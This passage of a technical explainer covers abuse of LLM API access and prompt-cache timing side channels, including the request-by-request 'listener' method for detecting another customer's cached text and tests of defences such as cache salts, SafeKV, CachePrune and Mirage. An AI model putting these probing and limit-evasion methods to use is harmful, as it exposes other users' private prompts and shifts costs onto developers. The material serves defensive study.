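|---|---|---|
| Payment after a number of free questions | 115 | 95 |
| Maximum length of a question | 68 | 63 |
| Instruction to the model to keep answers short | 52 | 27 |
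| Maximum number of output tokens, set by the app | 13 | 13 |
| Long answers cut off on the screen | 6 | 6 |

The question-length limit held in five apps because their servers checked the length too. In all six apps that cut off long answers, the server had already sent the full text to the phone, so the developer had paid for it and the attacker could read it.

A limit on the server can also fail if the server can't tell users apart. Some apps gave each new guest a token for a few free questions. An attacker could request a new token whenever the old one ran out, and the server counted each token as a new user.

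Encrypting or signing requests inside the app doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker controls the phone. Of 25 apps that did this, the researchers defeated 11 by making the app's own code produce the signatures. These measures slow an attacker down, but only the server can reliably refuse a request.

Removing an app from the store doesn't necessarily end the costs. Two apps were no longer on Google Play when the researchers tested them, but their servers still answered requests.

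### Turning free access into an API

The same technique works on free chatbots and coding tools. Hou and colleagues collected 513 open-source projects that turn such products into APIs. They started with 100 repositories found by hand, then ran 24 GitHub searches that returned 5,181 different repositories. They used an AI coding agent to help trace whether each project passed a caller's request to a free product and returned the answer. They reviewed every project they included, and also checked 100 of the repositories they had excluded and found two that belonged. If that rate holds for everything they excluded, they missed about 90 more.

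The activity is growing quickly, with 93% of the repositories created in 2026, including 253 from August to October. But most are obscure. The median project had one GitHub star (a user's bookmark or sign of approval), and ten projects had 89% of all the stars. The most common sources of free access were the web versions of DeepSeek (105 projects), Gemini (86), Qwen (57) and ChatGPT (37).

The Aurora project, for example, lets a program use ChatGPT without an OpenAI account or key. Aurora accepts a request in the format of OpenAI's paid API, opens an anonymous ChatGPT session and submits the text as if a visitor had typed it. It collects the answer as it arrives and returns it in the API's format.

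Another project, Antigravity-Tools-LS, manages a pool of free accounts for Google's coding tool Antigravity. It uses the first account with some allowance left and switches to another when that allowance runs out.

Hou and colleagues examined code rather than traffic, so they don't estimate how many requests these projects send or what those requests cost. They also left out projects that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs. For most of the products they studied, the company offering free access bears the cost. A business with a public chatbot is worse off because it may pay a provider for every token. When Chipotlai Max connected coding tools to Chipotle's support assistant, Chipotle or its supplier probably paid for the programming work.

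### Reselling the access

A seller who pays nothing for tokens can undercut any honest competitor. Hou and colleagues relay two reports of such sellers. According to the identity company Stytch, attackers created thousands of accounts at Kilo Code, a coding service, to collect free credits. They then sold the accounts or charged others to send requests through them. In August 2026, another identity company, Okta, described Poison Claude, a service that advertised cheap access and ran on promotional credits from Amazon Web Services.

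In both cases, the sellers exploited sign-up offers rather than stealing developers' keys. Both reports come from companies that sell protection against fake accounts. The reports show that a resale market exists, but not how much of it relies on stolen keys. A buyer usually can't tell whether the price is low because the seller has free credits, shares a subscription or uses a key that a developer left on a website. In the last case, the developer pays for all of the buyers' usage.

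Whether honest resale is allowed depends on the product and the contract. Among products that let people use models directly, Hou and colleagues found that the terms of ChatGPT and Claude Code restricted automated access, account sharing and redistribution. Of the 12 services whose terms didn't mention redistribution, 11 banned something else that redistribution projects commonly do, such as automating access or evading limits.

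Selling a product built on an API is different from passing on a consumer account. Anthropic's user profiles have one category for individual users of an application and another, called "passthrough", for companies to which a platform resells access to Claude, so Anthropic evidently expects some platforms to resell. The category doesn't by itself give every API customer permission to resell, and a developer who wants to should check the contract first.

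### When the provider sees only one account

One user can cause trouble for all the others even if nobody steals the key or gets around a limit. If a traveller repeatedly asks an airline's chatbot for help breaking into computer systems, those requests count against the airline's account.

Violations by different users also add up. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the API account. If an application has 50,000 users and one in a thousand sends a single forbidden request in a week, the account has 50 violations that week, one each from 50 users.

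Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to models with advanced hacking abilities when suspicious activity exceeds a certain level. The developer's whole organisation may lose access if requests aren't labelled by user. If they are labelled, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

Suspending an organisation can suddenly cut off many people who did nothing wrong. In April 2026, a company complained publicly that Anthropic had suspended more than 60 of its accounts without explanation and that it could appeal only through an online form. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* that Anthropic later restored the accounts and that the suspension appeared to be a false alarm. The accounts belonged to one company, not to users of a public application, and nothing suggests that one person's conduct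 caused the suspension.

### Labelling each user

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept identifiers that show which requests came from the same end user.

| Identifier | Whom it represents | What the developer sends | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `safety_identifier` | One end user | A hash of the username or email address, or a session ID for a visitor who isn't logged in | Restrict or block that user |
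| Anthropic's `user_id` | One end user | A random ID, a hash or another value with no obvious meaning | Trace abuse more precisely |
| Anthropic's user profile (in beta) | An end user, or a company that buys resold access | Optional details such as name, country, sign-up date and a hash of the email address | Link requests to that customer and record special approvals, such as one for cybersecurity work |

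OpenAI's safety identifier replaces an older field called `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. It is separate from `prompt_cache_key`, which OpenAI recommends as a defense against cache probing, so a developer who wants both protections has to send both values.

After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier from its models and can't currently unblock it, according to its *Safety checks*. If the decision was wrong, the traveller loses the service because of a company they may not have known was involved. The developer could get around the block by issuing a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

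Labels reduce the risk to the organisation without removing it. OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* makes passing on identifiers optional and makes a more modest claim, that they help pinpoint violations more precisely.

User identifiers help least when somebody has stolen the key, because the thief decides what each request contains. The thief can leave the identifier out or make up a new one each time. If it is left out, the requests count against the whole organisation. A thief who knew a real user's identifier could get that user blocked.

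A relay can pass user labels on to the provider. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its customers can attach a label to each request, so that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta can act against a single user instead of all the customer's traffic. If a relay uses its own credentials and drops the labels, its customers share a cache and also bear the consequences of one another's conduct. Anthropic's passthrough profiles solve only part of this problem because they identify the company that buys the resold access. That company's users still look like one customer unless somebody labels them too.

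### The privacy cost

The provider receives the prompts whether or not the developer attaches a user identifier, but the identifier links one person's prompts together. A question about a rare illness or a small employer's pension scheme may not identify the person who asked it. If both questions carry the same identifier, together they may be enough to work out who that person is.

Hashing an email address doesn't hide it from someone who can guess it, because they can hash a list of addresses the same way and look for a match. If two applications hash the same address without each adding its own secret, they also send the provider the same identifier, and the provider could link that person's activity in both. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address to avoid sending identifying information. A random ID that the developer stores with the user's account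 is safer. It still distinguishes users, but nobody can calculate it from an address, and it differs between applications.

Anthropic tells developers not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in its `user_id` field. Its user profiles can hold much more, although every detail is optional and, according to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, the company doesn't verify what the platform supplies. A platform can also create a link that sends its customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal. Asking for verification may be reasonable when a security company wants access to restricted abilities, but it is hard to justify when a traveller is asking about baggage.

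For most applications, a random ID for each user is worth the small loss of privacy, because without one the provider may cut off every user over one person's misuse. The choice is harder for medical or legal services, where linked prompts can reveal a patient's history or a client's plans. A legal application could use one ID per law firm instead of one per lawyer. The provider would then learn less about each person, but it could cut off the whole firm over one lawyer's misuse.

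## Can a provider share a cache between customers without leaking?

A shared cache leaks nothing only if customers get no noticeable benefit from one another's text, according to a proof Sun and Xiao published in November 2026. Other researchers have proposed compromises between one cache for everybody and a separate cache for each customer. These designs make it much harder to reconstruct a prompt, but most still let an attacker check whether somebody recently sent a known text.

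### Separate caches

The simplest protection is a cache salt, a value that the server adds when it labels cached blocks. vLLM accepts one with each request, in a field called `cache_salt`. As Sun and Xiao explain, the salt goes into the label of the first block, and each later label includes the one before it:

label 1 = hash(salt, block 1)

label n = hash(label n−1, block n)

Two customers with different salts get different labels for the same prompt, so neither can hit the other's cache entries. The operator has to control the salt, because a customer who could send another customer's salt would share that customer's cache. Yan and Zhang ran three published timing attacks against servers with three different models. The attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time on an unprotected server and never on one with salts.

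Salting causes more repeated computation when customers' prompts overlap more. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in three public collections of prompts.

| Collection | Reusable from the same user's requests | Reusable from other users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (chatbot conversations) | 7% | 25% |
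| Multiturn Chat | 31% | 9% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63% |

Salting preserves the cache reuse shown in the middle column but not the reuse shown in the last column. In Chu and colleagues' tests, separate caches increased time to first token (TTFT) by 2–9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8–39% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

How much separate caches slow responses also depends on the server's load. Yan and Zhang had 64 customers send prompts with the same opening. At eight requests a second, separate caches raised the time to first token (TTFT) only from 86 to 88 milliseconds. At 16 a second, they raised it from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds, because the server couldn't keep up with processing the same opening again for each customer.

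Both teams proposed alternatives to separate caches and tested workloads with a lot of overlap. A provider whose customers have little text in common would lose much less by separating caches.

### Matching larger pieces

Song and colleagues proposed sharing cached text between users only when a minimum number of tokens match, so an attacker has to guess several tokens at once. This reduces reuse very little, because a request loses the use of at most 15 matching tokens with vLLM's usual blocks of 16.

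A minimum length also gives only limited protection. Sun and Xiao point out that it doesn't prevent a membership test, because the test sends the whole suspected text. It also helps little if the attacker knows a form's wording and only has to guess among a few diseases.

### Sharing only harmless text

SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues developed, treats every new cache entry as private and shares it only after checking it for sensitive content. The checks run in the background, so they don't delay answers:

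- Fixed patterns look for items such as email addresses and ID numbers. On their own, they classified only 37–39% of the test texts correctly.
- A model with one billion parameters checks for less obvious personal details. It was about 97% accurate on ordinary test texts, but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts where the context mattered.
- If the small model is unsure, the main model checks the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this stage. A strong model such as DeepSeek-R1 was more than 90% accurate on the longer prompts.

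The main model can't correct the small one's confident mistakes, because it never sees those texts. SafeKV therefore also monitors each shared entry and makes it private again if the pattern of use looks suspicious. It divides the number of different users who hit the entry by the total number of hits. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger in two conflicting ways, as a sudden rise in this ratio and as a fall. An attacker with many accounts would raise the ratio and one with a single account would lower it, so a rule that looks for only one change could miss the other attacker. Either rule also needs several hits before it can react, but a membership test may need only one.

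In Chu and colleagues' tests of SafeKV, the attacker couldn't reliably distinguish cache hits from misses in over 94% of the test periods, on average. SafeKV also avoided much of the slowdown caused by separate caches. In conversations with DeepSeek-R1, separate caches made time to first token (TTFT) 118% longer than full sharing did, while SafeKV made it 34% longer.

CachePrune makes the same kind of decision for individual tokens. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with PromptPeek, found that an automatic detector marked only 2.3% of users' own text as personal information. In an ordinary prefix cache, one private name near the start prevents the server from sharing anything after it. CachePrune cuts out the name and shares the passages around it, wherever they appear in a later prompt.

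A stored passage still reflects the text that came before it in the original prompt. CachePrune therefore keeps only passages of at least 128 tokens whose tokens depend mainly on one another, and recomputes a quarter of their tokens when it reuses them. Answer quality scores fell slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28 on one set of questions and from 0.25 to 0.23 on another, and stayed at 0.24 on meeting summaries.

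The simulated attacker recovered none of the tokens that the detector had marked through the cache, because CachePrune never shares them. The attacker could still guess some from the surrounding text, getting 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% in meaning. CachePrune did not protect tokens that the detector missed.

CachePrune reduced time to first token (TTFT) on the meeting summaries from 1,554 milliseconds without sharing to 342. But Wu and colleagues had first sent a version of each prompt with only the sensitive words replaced, so the cache already held nearly all the rest of the prompt. Real customers' prompts would rarely match so closely.

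SafeKV and CachePrune mainly look for personal information, but a draft merger agreement may contain very little. If the server shares the cache for the rest of the draft, a rival law firm can still find out that somebody uploaded it. CachePrune has a stricter setting that shares only system prompts and documents the application retrieves. Even then, knowing which documents the application retrieved can reveal what a user asked.

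Sun and Xiao demonstrated this risk on an ordinary vLLM server. A program answered questions using 48 Wikipedia articles, split into 429 passages. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% of the time when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% by guessing.

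### Flagging text that a second customer uses

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) tracks who created each cache entry rather than judging what the text means. If Alice sends a text and Bob then sends the same opening, Bob benefits from the cache once, but the system flags the entry and restricts its reuse in later requests. Bob therefore can't keep guessing Alice's text one token at a time.

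In tests on nine models by Pennas and colleagues, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached work than separate caches did and reduced latency by up to 30%. It is designed to turn protection on only when an attacker could distinguish cache hits from misses. They found that the difference in time to first token (TTFT) between hits and misses grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and disappeared as the server became busier.

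Bob's first hit still tells him that somebody sent the text. CacheSolidarity is therefore better suited to stopping prompt reconstruction than membership tests.

### Adding noise and delays

KVGov, another 2026 design, delays responses by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. According to Sun and Xiao, KVGov's developer reported that this stopped a simulated version of PromptPeek in which a cache hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50.

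Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, delays responses only when a user appears to be probing. It counts how many different continuations a user sends after the same sensitive opening. By default, it responds normally to the first. If the user soon tries a second, Mirage starts delaying responses to prompts with that opening so that cache hits take as long as slow misses. It sets the target time at the 97th percentile of recent miss times, plus a margin.

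Mirage holds back the finished answer at the gateway, so the GPU can move on to other requests. It delays every piece of a streamed answer by the same amount, because delaying only the first piece would make the next ones arrive in a revealing burst. When several probes arrive together, it also randomises the order of the answers, which hides the ordering that PromptPeek relies on.

The score that triggers the delays falls by about 0.5% a second. After two quick guesses it is 2, and it takes this long to fall back to the threshold of 1:

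ln(1/2) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

Mirage cut the three attacks' success rates to 0.4% or less on every model. On one model, a legitimate first request took 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without protection, while requests under attack took 418. On the busy server with 64 customers, Mirage also avoided most of the slowdown that separate caches caused. TTFT was 611 milliseconds, compared with 1,858 with separate caches and 542 without protection.

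Mirage's undelayed first guess is a weakness. It helps little in reconstructing a long prompt, but someone who already has the merger agreement needs only that one probe. Mirage also keeps a separate score for each logged-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts would seem to get ten undelayed guesses. Yan and Zhang offer a setting that delays even the first request, but it raised TTFT for legitimate users from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

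A patient attacker could also wait between guesses. In a test that reset the score to zero before each guess and kept the victim's text in the cache throughout, the attacker recovered 76.5% of the secrets. Yan and Zhang consider this unrealistic because the server would normally evict the text during the long waits. Eviction is less certain when the provider promises to keep entries for half an hour or more.

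### The time saved reaches other requests

The defences above are meant to keep the response to a probe from revealing whether it hit the cache. Sun and Xiao showed that an attacker can detect a hit without looking at that response.

The serving programs they examined work in steps, each with a limit on the number of tokens it can process. vLLM's limit is 2,048 tokens per step on the L40S GPU they used. While requests are waiting, the next step starts as soon as the last one ends. If a request hits the cache, the server skips part of its prefill, and every request behind it moves forward.

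In one test, 16 requests were waiting behind a probe. When the probe had 1,024 cached tokens, each of the 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than when the probe missed the cache. Each request gets the full saving, not a share of it, because all of them wait behind the probe.

An attacker can therefore send "listeners", requests with new random text and one-token answers, and time those instead. On an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed only four requests:

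1. An opening request of 4,096 tokens fills the first two steps.
2. The probe contains the suspected text, followed by a few new tokens, say 48.
3. The first listener has 2,000 tokens.
4. The second listener has 2,048.

If the probe hits, its 48 new tokens and the first listener's 2,000 exactly fill the third step, and the listener's answer comes about 153 milliseconds after the answer to the opening request. If the probe misses, some of the listener's tokens have to wait for a fourth step, and the gap grows to more than 300 milliseconds. Even a 16-token hit saves the listener a full step. The attacker's one-shot advantage was at least 0.985, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test.

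On a busy server, other people's requests also take up space in each step, so the attacker sends groups of listeners before and after the probe. Listeners that finish in the same step get their answers together, which shows where each step ends. For a 1,024-token text, Sun and Xiao used listeners of 176 tokens, about 12 to a full step. The group before the probe shows how many listeners fit into each step at that moment. If the probe misses, its extra 1,024 tokens take up the space of about six listeners, so the next step boundary comes that much earlier. The whole set contained 20 requests for a 4,096-token text, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens.

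Sun and Xiao tested this on a single vLLM server while replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With the load at up to half of the server's capacity, one set of requests detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. The probe's own time to first token (TTFT) was almost useless under load, giving an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text.

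False alarms were also rare. Up to half of capacity, an attacker who answered "cached" only when the listeners clearly indicated a hit would have been wrong once in 782 trials without the victim's text. Sun and Xiao calculate that if one in 100 suspected texts is cached, a "cached" answer from this attacker is right at least 62% of the time. With the error rates of Song and colleagues' document test, it would be right about 15% of the time.

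### How other traffic disturbs the attack

A reading is reliable if no other request enters the service while the attacker is sending the set. Suppose other requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, and the attacker needs a window of w seconds. The chance that nobody else's request arrives in the window is

e^(−λw)

If the attacker sends all the requests at once, Sun and Xiao estimate the window at 22 milliseconds on their L40S.

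| Other requests per second | Chance of an undisturbed window |
|---|---|
| 2.27 | 95% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 80 | 17% |

The chance falls below 80% at about ten requests a second. Half of the server's capacity was only 2.27 to 2.93 requests a second, because the recorded requests had long prompts and answers. Servers that handle short requests can receive many more. Sending the attack's requests more slowly also lengthens the window.

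An extra request can disturb the attacker's reading, but it causes errors mainly when it takes up about as much of a step as the probe's missing text would. For a 1,024-token text, this happened with requests of about 500 to 1,500 tokens and certain longer ones. The attacker got 24 of 44 readings wrong when the extra request was one of these lengths, and 3 of 180 when it was another length. In another test, with short requests from other users, the attacker detected 4,096-token texts with an advantage of 1.00 even at 80 requests a second.

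The attack often fails on a very busy server because the victim's text has already left the cache. The advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 at three quarters of capacity. The table shows results for a 4,096-token text on other hardware. The router sent requests with the same opening to the same server when there were two or four servers.

| Set-up | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
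|---|---|---|
| Two L40S servers | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four L40S servers | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| One H100 server | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 0.98 | 0.44 |

When the 70-billion-parameter model ran at half of capacity, the attacker's requests overloaded the server and often pushed the victim's text out of the cache. If the router ignores where text is cached, a single probe can also go to a server that doesn't hold the victim's text.

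Shorter texts are harder to detect on GPUs that process more tokens per step. On two GPUs with a limit of 8,192 tokens per step, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. Sun and Xiao didn't test a commercial service, and under load their method tests for known texts rather than reconstructing unknown ones.

### Testing the defences against listeners

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying cache hits until they look like misses. Sun and Xiao considered a perfect version of this defence, in which the probe's response reveals nothing. The listeners still detected the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

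They then added KVGov's random delays to recorded responses from an idle server. For hits of 1,024 tokens or more, the advantage stayed at 0.986 or higher. Their formula for the minimum advantage shows why. If k listeners on each side of the probe have delays with standard deviation σ, and a miss makes the second group s milliseconds later, the advantage is at least

2Φ(s / (2√(2σ²/k))) − 1

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The formula leaves out the small variation in the server's own speed. With one listener on each side, a full step of 156 milliseconds and delays of 20 milliseconds, the result is 0.994. More listeners help the attacker because their random delays average out. In Sun and Xiao's tests, reducing the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds for every response.

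CacheSolidarity allowed the first hit, as designed, and the listeners detected it with an advantage of about 0.98. Its flags also leaked, because a victim's request can leave a flag that determines how much of a later probe hits the cache. The attacker could detect this almost as reliably. Before testing, Sun and Xiao had to fix an error in CacheSolidarity's public code that left old flags on reused memory. The code also lacked the part that turns protection on and off, so they kept protection on throughout. If that part relies on differences in the probe's own TTFT, it could leave protection off on servers where those differences have disappeared but listeners still work.

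Sun and Xiao argue that neither SafeKV nor CachePrune hides the timing of the text it shares, and that the attack therefore works on that text as it does on an unprotected server. They didn't run either system.

They neither tested nor cited Mirage, so its resistance to listeners can only be inferred. Mirage leaves the server's scheduling unchanged, so a hit would still move other requests forward. If the listeners contain unrelated text that Mirage doesn't classify as sensitive, Mirage would delay the probe but not the listeners, which would probably still reveal the hit. The result is harder to predict if the provider treats every request as sensitive, because Mirage might then delay the listeners too.

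A provider would have trouble detecting the attack from its bursts of requests with one-token answers, because an honest customer who sorts documents into categories can send similar bursts. Sun and Xiao argue that an attacker could imitate such a customer, and that any rule based on the pattern of requests would then block both equally often. Forcing gaps between requests works better on a busy server, where gaps of 5 milliseconds reduced the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text to between 0.56 and 0.66. On an idle server, gaps of up to 30 milliseconds didn't help.

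### Why a visible benefit is a leak

If a customer gets faster or cheaper answers because somebody else sent the same text, the customer can learn something about what others have sent. Sun and Xiao use this to derive a limit on how much customers can gain from sharing a cache.

The definition of leakage compares two situations. In the first, an account sends a text that it shares with others, and in the second it sends an equally long random text. The leakage, ε, is the largest difference that this change can make to the probability of anything the other customers observe, including response times, bills and errors. If ε is 0, the other customers can't tell the two situations apart.

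Now suppose k other accounts have sent a text that a customer also uses. Replace it with random text in one of those accounts at a time. Each replacement can change the probabilities by at most ε, so all k replacements can change them by at most kε. At the end, nobody else has sent the text and the customer gets no benefit from sharing it. The average benefit was therefore at most

R × k × ε

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. For example, if a request times out after ten seconds, R is ten seconds. With three other accounts and a permitted leakage of 0.01, sharing can save the customer at most 0.3 seconds on average. With no leakage, it can't save any time at all.

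This limit is much looser for popular text. With 1,000 other accounts, the formula gives 100 seconds, which is longer than the request could take. A provider might therefore share a text only after a secret, randomly chosen number of accounts have sent it. But an attacker with enough accounts could reach that number alone. If the attacker also knew when the victim would send the text, listeners could detect the victim's cache hit.

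The theorem covers customers who stay within the rate limits used to measure the leakage. It assumes that the attacker isn't using the victim's account, that the lengths of the victim's answers are fixed in advance, and that the victim's later requests don't depend on the content of those answers. It also assumes that processing time depends on the size of requests, not their content, which excludes mixture-of-experts models. The attack still worked on one such model. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the benefit to very large customers while hiding it from everyone else.

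A provider can share a cache between customers and hide the time it saves from them. In Sun and Xiao's design, the server skips cached work but releases each answer when it would have been ready without sharing between customers. The server has to simulate that schedule and add a pause wherever it can't predict exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a busy server, these pauses would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token cache hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. The idle GPU time might still save energy. The proof that the design leaks nothing covers only a single server and requires a kind of calculation that the tested version of vLLM doesn't support.

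Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group whose members trust one another. A provider that still wants to share the cache more widely should make this optional and tell customers what the sharing can leak. The provider can separate accounts by itself, but it needs the application's help to separate users within an account.

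## How can an application or relay keep its own users apart?

A provider's cache can separate the users behind one account only if the application or relay marks which requests belong to which user, in a form that the cache enforces. In their KeyPooling study, Sun and colleagues derive a rule that the application or relay can follow in two ways. It can send each user's requests to a cache domain that the provider enforces, such as a separate organisation or workspace. Otherwise, it must attach a namespace based on the user's login to the requests, and that namespace must reach every final cache lookup and write.

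The rule also covers retries, fallbacks and any second relay, because a single route that drops the namespaces puts Alice's and Bob's prompts back into one cache.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | What separates the users | Where it is available now | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate organisations or workspaces | A boundary that the provider documents and enforces | Extra OpenAI organisations on request; up to 100 workspaces per organisation on Anthropic's own API | Too few for a large relay |
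| Bring your own key (BYOK) | The boundary between customers' own provider accounts | Relays that support it, including OpenRouter | Every customer needs a provider account |
| Enforced namespace | A value for each user that the cache includes when it matches prompts | vLLM and SGLang on the operator's own servers; DeepSeek documents a similar label | Every step has to pass the value on |
| OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` | Separate reporting and billing of cache hits | OpenAI's API | OpenAI doesn't promise to hide differences in timing |
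| Marker early in the prompt | Different text from that point on | Any service with an ordinary prefix cache | Uses tokens and may affect answers |

Separate workspaces suit a company with a few products, but not a chatbot with 50,000 users. A developer also can't rely on every feature called a "workspace" to separate caches. This includes workspaces on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's *Projects and workspaces on the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes as separating access and costs.

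Bring-your-own-key (BYOK) works for developers who buy from a relay, but an airline can't expect its travellers to supply API keys. Fahey recommends BYOK to relay customers with private prompts, though they lose some of the convenience and pricing that attracted them to the relay.

If the application keeps its own semantic cache, it has to divide that by user too.

### OpenAI's cache key

A developer can attach a `prompt_cache_key` to each request. When the key was only a routing hint, requests from two users with different keys could still go to the same machine and share its cache.

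OpenAI now says the key separates cache reuse between groups of requests, and recommends a stable value for each customer, such as `support:customer_123`. The key still influences routing on models before GPT-5.6, but its main purpose on later models is "separate cache accounting".

Users with separate keys may share a cache even if their usage is reported separately. According to OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics*, a request reported as a miss after a change of key may still have used cached data, so Bob might get his answer sooner. Separate keys should stop the easiest attack, which reads the token count, but a developer with sensitive prompts shouldn't rely on them alone.

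The cache key applies to the whole request, so users with different keys can't share the discount on a common system prompt. OpenAI advises developers to leave the key out unless they need it, so an application's users share a cache by default.

### Building a namespace

As with a cache salt, customers can't be allowed to choose their own namespaces. Sun and colleagues propose that the relay compute the value itself:

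namespace = first 128 bits of HMAC(K, "tenant/v1", d, m, v, φ)

HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key, K, which only the relay holds. The procedure has five steps:

1. The relay checks the customer's login and finds their internal ID, d.
2. It combines d with the model m, the provider or deployment v, and the policy version φ. It also records the length of each field. Otherwise, customer "1" with model "23" and customer "12" with model "3" would produce the same text.
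3. It computes the HMAC and keeps 128 bits of the result.
4. It discards any cache key that the customer sent and uses its own value instead.
5. It passes the value along the whole route. If any part of the route can't carry it, the relay refuses the request.

Alice gets the same namespace each time, so she can still reuse her own cached prompts. Bob can't calculate her namespace without K. The version number lets the relay change its rules without mixing old and new cache entries.

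Two customers could get the same namespace by accident, but the probability is at most

(wN)² / 2^129

where N is the number of customers and w is the number of versions the relay accepts at once. With 10 million customers and two versions, this is about 6 × 10^-25.

Refusing requests makes the service less reliable. Sun and colleagues simulated 50,000 gateway histories that included failures, retries and interrupted answers. The relay refused to continue in 8,389 of them (17%) and never fell back to a weaker form of separation. The simulation included failures on purpose, so a real relay should refuse far fewer requests.

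The method works only if the provider enforces the namespace. Sun and colleagues found no provider that offered this to API customers in August 2026, so they tested the method with OpenAI's cache key.

### Testing the separation

Sun and colleagues modified the NewAPI gateway to compute the namespace and connected it to OpenAI. They then ran the four-request test, in which the second count shows whether Bob detected Alice's text.

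| Arrangement | Cached tokens in the four responses | Trials in which Bob detected Alice's text |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | [0, 1024, 1024, 0] | 3 of 3 |
| Bob's software sends the same cache key as Alice's | [0, 1024, 1024, 0] | 3 of 3 |
| The relay replaces both keys with its own values | [0, 0, 1024, 0] | 0 of 3 |

All 36 requests reached the same model, and only the cache key changed. Alice's repeats still hit the cache in every trial, so the relay hadn't turned caching off.

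The test was small, with only three hits and three misses. Chance would divide them this neatly in 2 of 20 arrangements (p = 0.10), although a random text is very unlikely to hit the cache by accident. The test also measured token counts, not delays, so the result is consistent with either a separate cache or a shared cache with separate accounting.

In local tests with a simulated provider, letting each customer choose a different cache key separated customers on every gateway except LiteLLM, whose chat adapter drops the key. Giving each customer a separate upstream credential separated them on all five gateways. In a test where Bob's credential failed, his requests failed, Alice's still worked, and no gateway switched him to her credential.

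These settings are easy to get wrong. In a trial run on MetaAPI, a broad rule about which models a customer could use bypassed the rule that limited the customer to one route. An operator should run the four-request test on every route, then repeat it with a forged cache key and with the main route switched off.

### Sharing only public text

Fully separating users raises costs because the provider has to process and store the same system prompt for each of them. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it. Suppose 100 users share a system prompt of 5,000 tokens, each sends one request, and the cache entries stay in place throughout. Storing the prompt separately for each user would cost $5.00, while storing it once and reading it 99 times would cost about $0.15.

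| Requests per user | One shared cache | Separate caches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.15 | $5.00 | 34 |
| 20 | $2.05 | $6.90 | 3.4 |

If 100 users send one request each, a shared cache needs one write of the system prompt ($0.05) and 99 reads ($0.001 each), while separate caches need 100 writes. The users' own text and the answers cost the same either way if nobody repeats another user's text, so the difference is proportionally smaller in the total bill.

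Sun and colleagues propose sharing the public opening of a prompt across users and keeping everything after it separate. The operator registers fixed templates as public, and everything else is private by default, including retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories and instructions for a particular user. The relay therefore doesn't have to judge whether a draft contract, for example, looks sensitive. The method fails if somebody registers a template that contains changing private text.

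The cost estimate comes from replaying 5,713 requests from 3,000 real chatbot conversations, with one of five public agent prompts added to the start of each request. Cached text cost a tenth of the normal price to read and 1.25 times that price to store.

| Arrangement | Modelled cost compared with one shared cache |
|---|---|
| Public opening shared, private text separate | 1.7–2.5% higher |
| Everything separate | 2.29–3.14 times as high |

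The conversations averaged fewer than two requests each, which probably makes full separation look more expensive than it would be for users who send many requests, because they spread the cost of storing the opening over all of them. But with some current models, cached text costs much less than a tenth of the normal price, so losing a shared cache costs more.

Full separation can also reduce how much traffic an application can handle. Anthropic doesn't count cache reads towards its input-token limit, so an application that gives up shared reads uses more of its allowance. This doesn't apply to OpenAI, which counts cached tokens towards its limit.

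#### Why the split must match the cache's blocks

A cache that works in blocks of 128 tokens can't share part of a block. Suppose the public opening has 1,500 tokens. Eleven blocks cover the first 1,408, and the twelfth covers tokens 1,409 to 1,536, which include the first 36 tokens of private text. If the cache treats the twelfth block as public, Bob can test for those 36 tokens.

The operator can end the shared part at token 1,408 and process the remaining 92 public tokens separately for each user, or extend the public opening to 1,536 tokens. In the replay, no private tokens were available to other customers once the shared part ended at a block boundary.

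#### Placing a marker in the prompt

OpenAI's cache key can't split a prompt partway through, but a marker can. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends this order:

1. The system prompt
2. An identifier for the user or session
3. Retrieved documents and tool results
4. The user's text

All users can then share the system prompt, and their prompts differ from the identifier onwards. Any block that includes the identifier differs between users, so the developer doesn't have to align the identifier with a block boundary.

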